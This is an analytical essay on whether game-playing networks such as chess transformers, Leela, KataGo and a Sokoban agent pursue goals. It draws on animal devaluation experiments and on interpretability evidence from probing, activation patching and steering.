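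A quicker test needs no retraining, because the transformer's input includes the counter for the fifty-move rule. The tester picks a won position with both a quick checkmate and a harmless waiting move, then raises the counter until the waiting move would lead to a draw. A player that aims to win but has no preference among wins should now give checkmate, much as Leela reportedly did when the limit came close. If the transformer kept waiting, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might not aim to win, or its training might have included too few positions with a high counter for it to learn what the counter means.

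The counter doesn't help with draws by repetition, which occur when the same position comes up three times. The transformer's input doesn't include how often a position has occurred, so when it walks into such a draw, that is no evidence about its goal. Ruoss and colleagues checked whether a move would complete a third repetition and, if so, set its score to 50%. The rule for choosing moves stayed the same, and with this information added, the transformer avoided the draw whenever a better move was available.

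## Unfamiliar positions: a chess transformer and a Go network off their usual ground

The generalization criterion requires a goal-directed system to keep pursuing the same outcome when circumstances change. Psychologists have standard tests for this in animals, and these can be adapted for engines.

### Levers and spoiled food

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which animals learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then made them dislike the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. When the animals returned to the lever, those with moderate training pressed it less. No food arrived during this test, so they couldn't have learned from the results to press less. They must have connected the lever with the food and the food with feeling sick. Heavily trained animals tend to keep pressing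 out of habit, according to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*.

Being full or unwell might make an animal press a lever less for any reward. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controls for this by letting mice drink their fill of one of two flavours before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned by pressing than after drinking the other one.

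A second test, contingency degradation, keeps the reward the same but changes the effect of the action. The experimenter delivers the food whether or not the animal presses, and a goal-directed animal presses less because pressing no longer affects whether it gets food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour by these two tests.

Failing a test of goal-directedness is harder to interpret. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that researchers had positive tests for goal-directed control but no comparable one for habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students to press keys for money and then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most students adjusted, but those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions,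 so at least some were probably still trying to earn money.

### An agent would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

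Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. When the experimenter swaps the two cheese probabilities, a mouse that knows about the swap heads left. If the ice also gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should head right again.

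The method can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so it wants the position only as a means to the cheese. Similarly, a chess player who captures pieces only to win the game should lose interest in captures if they stopped helping.

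The mouse has to know about the change, and this condition rules out some machines. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, since the policy can't adapt once training ends, but the policy and its training process together can.

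### Making stalemate a win

Stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, normally counts as a draw. Making it a win for the player who forces it raises the value of an outcome, the reverse of devaluation. Letting pawns move sideways changes what actions do, which is closer to the mouse on the ice. Deciding every game by a coin toss would be a form of contingency degradation, because a player who cares only about the result would have no reason to prefer one move over another.

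Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. White has six legal moves, and under the normal rules they all draw. Moving the king to e6 gives stalemate, and after any other move Black takes the pawn. If stalemating the opponent counts as a win, king to e6 is the only winning move.

Stockfish would find the stalemating move at once if a programmer changed its search to score stalemate as a win. Earlier in the game it would adapt less well, because its evaluation network learned under the old rules and would underrate many endings with an extra pawn. The programmer has arguably given Stockfish a new goal instead of telling it about a new rule. But lithium chloride also changes what an animal wants, and the experimenter then checks whether the animal's actions change without more practice, as Stockfish's would.

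A frozen policy network has no input that describes the rules, so it would give the same six probabilities as before and could play the winning move only by luck. AlphaZero with its old networks and the new rules in its search would be an intermediate case. It could find the stalemate when the search reached it, but its networks would still guide the search based on the old rules.

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) instead trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps on each of nine rule changes, including this one. When it then played itself at a minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess, 51.1% when stalemate was a win, and 54.0% in "torpedo" chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere. In a large share of games, AlphaZero used moves that only the new rules allowed, often several times, so the training process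 clearly adapted.

Whether retraining counts as AlphaZero adapting depends on what we want to explain. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and this seems right as an explanation of why AlphaZero plays to win. But we can't rely on a training process that has stopped to predict what a finished network will do in a new situation. The retrained networks also kept none of the old weights, so their play isn't evidence of what the old networks were doing. And if retraining counts, a tablebase counts too, because its builder could recompute it with stalemate scored as a win. The animal experiments suggest a stricter standard, since experimenters withhold the food during the test to prevent relearning.

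The frozen network fails by that standard, but so would an animal that had never tasted the spoiled food. A fairer test would be to train one network on many sets of rules, with the current rules as part of its input, and then try it on a combination it had never seen. A network that changed its play immediately would be adapting without retraining.

### A shuffled back rank

Chess960 keeps the goal of chess and the way the pieces move, but the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. The network doesn't have to be told about the change, because everything new is visible on the board.

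Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer, which has 9 million parameters and predicts Stockfish's scores, on Chess960. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was 2054 in ordinary fast chess and 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 515 points is large. The team didn't report this test for their largest network.

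*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* gives a more controlled comparison, using a 270-million-parameter network trained to output the move Stockfish would choose. The network played 500 games of ordinary chess and 500 of Chess960 against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. On a scale where the six players average zero, its rating fell from +88 in ordinary chess to −110 in Chess960, and it dropped from third place to fifth. On Lichess, where its opponents were mostly human but included some computers, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The paper attributes the difference between the two results to Stockfish searching the same way in both games, whereas people also rely on memorised openings. A drop in Chess960 therefore doesn't prove that a player lacks the goal of winning, since many people who want to win also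 play worse in it.

The network also did well on puzzles containing pieces that could only have come from promoting a pawn, such as a third queen, even though its training data had excluded all such positions. It solved 54.7% of these puzzles completely, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. Puzzles are a good test because usually only one move works, so generally sensible play isn't enough.

The same paper tested the network on stranger positions, with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone king. The network still made legal moves 90% of the time, but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. The low match rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because White is so far ahead that many moves probably win, and a network that plays any winning move equally readily need not pick Stockfish's.

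Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of the largest Ruoss transformer to recognise six strategic ideas in ordinary chess, then tested them on 240 positions from Chess960. For knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away, the accuracy of their best method fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes, like the network, were trained only on ordinary chess, so some of the errors may come from the probes rather than the network.

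One variant, Horde, changes the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, so the network faced a version built for chess variants. According to the paper's table of results, the network won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours. The paper takes the better result with Black as a sign that the network coped with the new goal. However, Black won 58% of all games in the tournament, so Black had the easier side. Capturing pieces is also usually good in ordinary chess, so a network that had learned only to capture pieces would win some games of Horde without any change of goal.

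### KataGo and the ring

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary's training resembled AlphaZero's, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. This training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

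The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 rounds of search per move, a setting strong enough to beat any human. At 10 million rounds per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, yet it loses to amateurs. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top KataGo program in over 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start.

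KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games (at first 0.08%) from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but not new versions of it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won, including one result from the earlier paper.

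| Defence | Search rounds per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped defend against some attacks. According to *Beyond the Board*, the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when that network had 65,536 rounds of search per move. After the nine rounds of training, another new adversary won 81% of games at 512 search rounds per move but only 4% at 4,096.

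The transformer result matters because KataGo's developer had suggested that the vulnerability might come from its type of network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is now the likelier cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn what a different opponent could do. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two types of network and reports that this greatly reduces the success of an attacker that had won about 70% of the time. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

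Nearly all the reliable attacks use some form of ring. One exception is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 rounds of search, but worked less well when the search was deeper.

### No goal, or false beliefs?

These failures could mean that the programs never had the goal of winning and only learned moves that usually lead to it. They could also mean that the programs have the goal but misjudge unfamiliar positions, like the students who misunderstood their instructions.

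For KataGo with search, the second explanation is much better. Its search ranks moves by expected result, and its estimates show that it wrongly judged the ring to be safe. If the ring were safe, protecting it would waste a move. More search also makes KataGo harder to beat, as we would expect if looking further ahead corrects some of its mistakes.

Explaining a bad move by a false belief is only useful if we can measure the belief separately from the move. Otherwise, we could reconcile any bad move with the goal of winning by inventing a belief that justifies it, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. KataGo's value network makes this separate measurement possible, and researchers have tried to read beliefs from the activations of language models for a similar purpose.

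KataGo's policy network on its own is a harder case, because no search connects its moves to the estimates. *Adversarial Policies* compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26, and training against the attack changed the same channels. In a position where the ring could still be saved, one could replace the activity in these channels with activity from the matching position without a ring. Suppose this made the estimate accurate. If the network now preferred the saving move, that would favour a false belief as the explanation for its original move, but if its preference stayed the same, the move would look more like a habit.

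The version of the chess transformer that predicts win percentages plays the move with the highest one, so its bad moves in Chess960 must come almost entirely from bad predictions. The version that outputs a move directly has no such prediction to check. Its puzzle results suggest that it learned something that applies beyond familiar positions, but they don't show whether that includes a goal.

A tester could look for Chess960 positions in which a popular opening move loses a piece because the back rank is different. If the network played the move anyway, a probe could check whether its activations represented the threat. If the threat wasn't represented, that would be enough to explain the mistake. If it was, and changing that information had no effect on the move, the network would be acting out of habit.

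A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has nearly the right concept of a safe group, with one or two bugs, or so many errors that someone can always train a new attack. The failed defences make the first less likely, even though most of the attacks are closely related. If KataGo has the goal of winning, it should still defend well wherever its estimates are accurate, so an opponent who knows about the ring can't assume it will play badly elsewhere.

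## Leela's policy network: look-ahead inside a single pass

A policy network that plays without external search is the hardest case for a mechanistic definition of goal-directedness, because we can't easily tell from its weights or its moves whether it looks ahead. It might rely only on patterns, such as the rule that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed.

The network has limited computation for looking ahead. It runs through its layers once per move and does the same amount of computation for easy and hard positions. With about 35 legal moves per position, there are about 43,000 possible three-move lines. A 15-layer network has 15 steps to process them, although each step can do many computations at once. It can't search the way Stockfish does, but it might follow a few promising lines.

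Several researchers have looked for evidence of look-ahead within a single pass of Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which normally guides the engine's search. A slightly smaller version of the network they studied reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess when playing without search.

### One token per square

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela that is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a transformer language model does for each token (a word or part of a word). It scores a move using only the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

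Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might store information about a future move on the squares involved in that move. If so, they would know which squares to examine.

The researchers needed positions in which pattern recognition alone was unlikely to find the right move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line of at least three moves, counting both sides' moves. They threw out every puzzle in which a tiny network, with less than 1% of Leela's parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves a probability of at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles,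 or 2.5% of the original set.

In one of them, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates by moving from d4 to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight doesn't go there.

### What happens on h4

Activation patching needs a second position to take activity from. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred "corrupted" boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a board only if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the tiny network's output hardly changed. Such a board spoils the winning line without altering anything a simple heuristic would detect. In the example, the change is on h6.

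They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activity on one square, in one layer, with activity from the corrupted board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, which are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

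For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the strongest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% only to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever of 61 others had the largest effect.

In the knight puzzle, patching has the strongest effect at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two boards differ at h6 and Leela calculates the knight move's score at g6. Neither reason applies to h4, but look-ahead would explain the effect there.

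If the information is on h4, some part of the network must move it to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 30% of the puzzles, the largest weight was the one that lets the first move's landing square take information from the third move's landing square. Setting this single weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

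Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. In 78 of the 360 heads, the weights match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. A rook head, for example, could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square, except to the square it came from. They used puzzles that continue past the third move, so that it had consequences to compute. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

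Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move's landing square from Leela's activations, given the first move's landing square. It was right in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe itself wasn't computing most of the answers.

Together, the probe and the interventions are good evidence of look-ahead, but they come from unusual positions, all of which Leela gets right. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles, where zeroing the special weight in L12H12 even mattered less than zeroing all the others.

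Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle, and they have not fully described the algorithm. A stronger test would be to write a different plan into the network and see whether the network follows it, as researchers have done with a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

### Five and seven moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran similar tests on longer, seven-move puzzles, in which the player makes the odd-numbered moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square also affected the choice of first move. The effect was strong when the player had just sacrificed a piece on one square and then struck on another, moderate when the last three moves all landed on different squares, and weak when the fifth move captured a piece that had just moved.

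Leela's look-ahead seems to reach its limit at about the seventh move. A probe for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, and patching the move's landing square had a small effect.

These results are some evidence against the most serious alternative explanation, that Leela has memorised what winning combinations look like. On this view, h4 matters because it is part of a familiar pattern, and nothing in the network represents a future rook move. But Cruz found that the kind of puzzle had much the same effect on the third move as on the fifth. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some puzzles. Memorising separate patterns wouldn't obviously produce one mechanism that works for both the third and fifth moves.

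Cruz concedes that the results can't show whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. The difference may not be sharp, because a network that recognises "a sacrifice here, then a blow there" on any squares, and at more than one point in a line of play, has something like a rule for looking ahead.

### Does Leela search?

Search compares several lines of play, so following a single line doesn't count. Cruz looked for signs of comparison in 609 puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each led to a clear continuation. Patching the landing square of the third move in either line often made Leela more likely to start the other. Leela therefore seems to follow both lines during the same pass.

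But this doesn't show that Leela compares moves while computing their scores. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the others. Cruz's results would look the same if Leela scored each move separately and compared only the final scores.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* suggests that something like this happens in BT4, the newer Leela network. The paper breaks the network's computation into small units called features, many of which correspond to a chess idea, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. For each of BT4's two most likely moves, the paper lists the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. On average, only 7.05% of the features on either list are on both. The overlap is 13.7% when the same piece makes both moves, and 1.63%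 when one move is a clear favourite.

The features for different moves also have little effect on each other. In positions with a clear favourite, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but later features for the rival move by only 1.8%.

This is search in a weak sense, because Leela follows more than one line and then plays the move with the highest score. There is much less evidence that it compares the opponent's possible replies, as minimax does. Cruz's probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the landing squares of those moves had no strong effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to need much computation. They also point out that patching might miss this comparison, since hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the player's move look worse.

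A proper search would also be more reliable. *Tracing the Thought* describes a position in which White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Even a search one move deep would find this move, but BT4 gives it a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7.

Removing White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it has nearly the same effect (90.6%). The paper attributes this to BT4 giving too much weight to defence. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and without it the queen appears to be in danger and has to move. If so, BT4 finds the mate partly for the wrong reason. The explanation is incomplete, however, because White could also save the queen by capturing on d7, and the probability of that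 move falls from 26.1% to 0.6%.

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an optimizer searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. The studies of Leela have found such options inside the network, at least in some positions, but they haven't identified an objective that ranks them. The network predicts who will win, but nobody has shown that its look-ahead uses this prediction to choose a move. On present evidence, Leela's policy network looks ahead but isn't clearly an optimizer in this sense.

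### Forgotten solutions

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek asked what Leela would play if it stopped partway through a pass. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and sent the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gives each layer its own move probabilities, so each layer can be used to solve puzzles and play games. They tested the same network as Jenner and colleagues and numbered its layers from 0 to 14.

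The table shows how well some of these layers play. It also shows their results on a puzzle in which Black can force checkmate in two turns, starting with queen takes f1.

| Stopping point | Rating | Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
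| Layer 13 | 1670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 2268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Layer 12 assigns a high probability to the mating move. The full network instead retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind according to Stockfish.

Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when shown the position where that move comes up. Several other Leela networks also have forgotten puzzles.

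A middle layer can rank the correct move highly without the network having worked it out. In the table, layer 0 gives the mating move 45.7%, but nearly all the other moves it ranks highly are captures too. It seems to favour captures in general, and a player who always captured something would play many winning sacrifices by accident.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. A probe identified that square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In the puzzle from the table, zeroing the special weight in L12H12 lowered the mating move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead still contributed to the move's score but no longer determined which move Leela played.

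The most direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. Zeroing the special weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, while zeroing all the head's other weights did so in 9.8%. Also cutting a second route through another head raised the share to 44.4%. Look-ahead may matter in more of the puzzles than these figures show, because the information could also take other routes. But in many of them, the middle layers may have had the right move for simpler reasons.

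### Playing it safe

In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% of cases and a capture in 77.9%, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. This suggests that the last layers bias the network toward safe moves.

To test this, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that scores features such as king safety and threats separately. For each feature c, they calculated how much a layer's choice of moves would change it on average:

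Δc = sum over legal moves m of p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)].

Here p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers tend to give higher probability to moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers tend to give more probability to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then found a direction in the activations that pushes the network towards moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and steered the network by subtracting this direction at layer 13, just before the final layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the steering strength. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering in random directions helped much less.

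This fits the idea that a learned preference for safety overrides the solutions, but puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions. Nearly all the forgotten ones begin with a check, a capture or a sacrifice, so almost any push towards such moves should help. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which had no forgotten solution to recover. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety measures were just a proxy for these types of moves, and found that this explained only part of the effect. They don't know how the network implements the preference.

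The last layers generally help a lot, and the table shows that the final layer alone adds about 600 rating points. When Sandmann and colleagues stopped the network at layer 13, it found the first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves. In one of these puzzles, layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen for nothing, but the full network plays the winning knight sacrifice. The late layers seem to reject many bad moves and some good ones.

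### When the evaluation and the move disagree

Leela's value network shares its 15 layers with the policy network and has its own small output stage. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it predicts a better chance of winning for the player after the correct move than after the policy network's move. For the puzzle in the table, it predicts a 99.8% chance for Black after queen takes f1 and 0.3% after queen to c8. A short program that tried every legal move and played the one with the best prediction, like the one Ruoss and colleagues used with their chess transformer, would force mate in this puzzle.

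The value network gives a high chance of winning only when it receives the position after the correct move. In the original position, it gives Black a 1.4% chance. Across all forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the player's chance is 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. For solved puzzles, the average before the move is 63.0%. When both networks receive the same position from a forgotten puzzle, they roughly agree, since the policy network doesn't play the winning move and the value network gives a low chance of winning. The missed wins therefore don't show that Leela knows how to win and chooses not to.

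This looks more like a false belief than a strange goal. Leela misjudges the position, much as KataGo misjudges the ring of stones, and plays a move that would make more sense if no win were available.

The middle layers complicate this explanation, because they rank the winning move first. Researchers could investigate this by applying the value network's output stage after each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did for the policy network. If it predicted a win at layer 12 and a loss at the end, the last layers would have overturned a correct evaluation. If it never predicted a win, the middle layers would have favoured the right move with no sign that they had evaluated it as winning, and it would be misleading to say that the network had solved the puzzle and forgotten the answer.

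Leela's training gives little support for the idea that its goal is to play safe. The policy network learns to imitate how often a search tries each move, and Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its tries went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the winning move and away from the safe one.

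However, a network can learn something other than what its training rewards. Safe play usually helps to win games, so a preference for it might be a means to winning, a habit or a goal in its own right. Checkmates could help distinguish these possibilities, because danger stops mattering once the game is over. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate. If a probe showed that the final layers still represented the mate as available, and the network played safe anyway, its preference for safety would not be just a means to winning.

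These results are a problem for any definition that requires only a planning mechanism. Such a definition would make Leela just as goal-directed when it fails to play a forced mate as when it plays one, because its look-ahead is active in both cases. Most mechanistic definitions also require the mechanism to select the action, but a researcher who finds the mechanism could easily assume that it does. Someone who had studied L12H12 only in solved puzzles might have expected it to determine the move in forgotten ones too, which would have been wrong in thousands of cases.

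A mechanistic definition therefore needs a measure of how much the planning controls the action, and in which situations. The control doesn't have to be complete for a system to count as goal-directed. A human player who finds a queen sacrifice but distrusts the calculation and plays a safe move is still trying to win.

The answer also depends on whether we mean the network alone or the whole engine. When Sandmann and colleagues restored Leela's external search, the engine played the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a limit of 8 positions per search, and in 99.1% with a limit of 2,048. The search tries the correct move, the value network evaluates the new position as winning, and the engine changes its choice.

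## A Sokoban agent whose plans can be read and changed

The chess studies only disrupted a network's information about future moves. Researchers went further with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They wrote different plans into the network and tested whether it carried them out.

The version they used has an 8×8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square by walking into it if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make the level unsolvable. As in chess, the rules define success, but there is no opponent.

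### Thinking time

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Sokoban by trial and error. It received a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. Nobody gave it the rules, a search program or any training in predicting the next position. The network is recurrent, so it keeps activations from one step to the next and can build on earlier computation. It has three layers and runs through them three times per step.

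Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent plans by its behaviour rather than by what happens inside it. They looked for three signs: a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. They also considered how to describe a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, which is roughly what the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's scores does.

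The agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of four. When it was trained on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for a smaller version. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

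The agent also takes extra time without being made to. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and noticed that it sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, usually in the first five steps. This lowers its reward, so training should have removed the behavior unless it was useful. Forcing the agent to wait six steps eliminated about 75% of the early loops. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving replaced much of the walking with waiting.

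We would expect all this from a planner, but it doesn't rule out an agent that relies on many good rules of thumb. Information takes time to spread across the network's map of the board, so extra computation steps might help even if the network never represents a route.

### Arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

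To find plans, the researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square. One was whether the agent would step onto the square again, and from which side. The other was whether the agent would push a box off it again, and in which direction. Both depend on the agent's later moves, so they could label the squares only after each game ended.

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Most squares are never used again, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and rarely applies that label to other squares. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes given the raw contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and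 0.31 for the fourth.

That baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of one square reveal little about where a box will go. With a 3-by-3 patch of squares, the raw-input probes scored 0.40 to 0.42 and the network probes 0.93 to 0.94. Probes for the agent's next ten actions in order did only slightly better than their baseline. The agent therefore seems to represent its plan as directions assigned to squares rather than as a sequence of actions.

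Drawing the arrows after each round of computation shows how the plan forms. Several chains of arrows grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. In some levels, the first plan sends a box down a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind it to push, and a longer route soon replaces it. In others, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target, then gives one of them a new target. These examples are the main evidence for the evaluation condition, and they were selected from hand-made levels.

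Another set of levels shows how the arrows change with thinking time. Each level has a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a box next to it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. With extra time, the arrows spread back from the far end to the entrance, and the agent then pushes the near box out of the way. The agent solved at least half the levels with the shortest corridors, of two squares, without extra thinking steps, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors.

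### Writing in a different plan

Bush and colleagues then steered the agent by editing its activations. To give a square a label, they added the pattern that a probe had learned for that label to the square's activations. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. In the test, they added the "never" label to the squares of the short route and an arrow label at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

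| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

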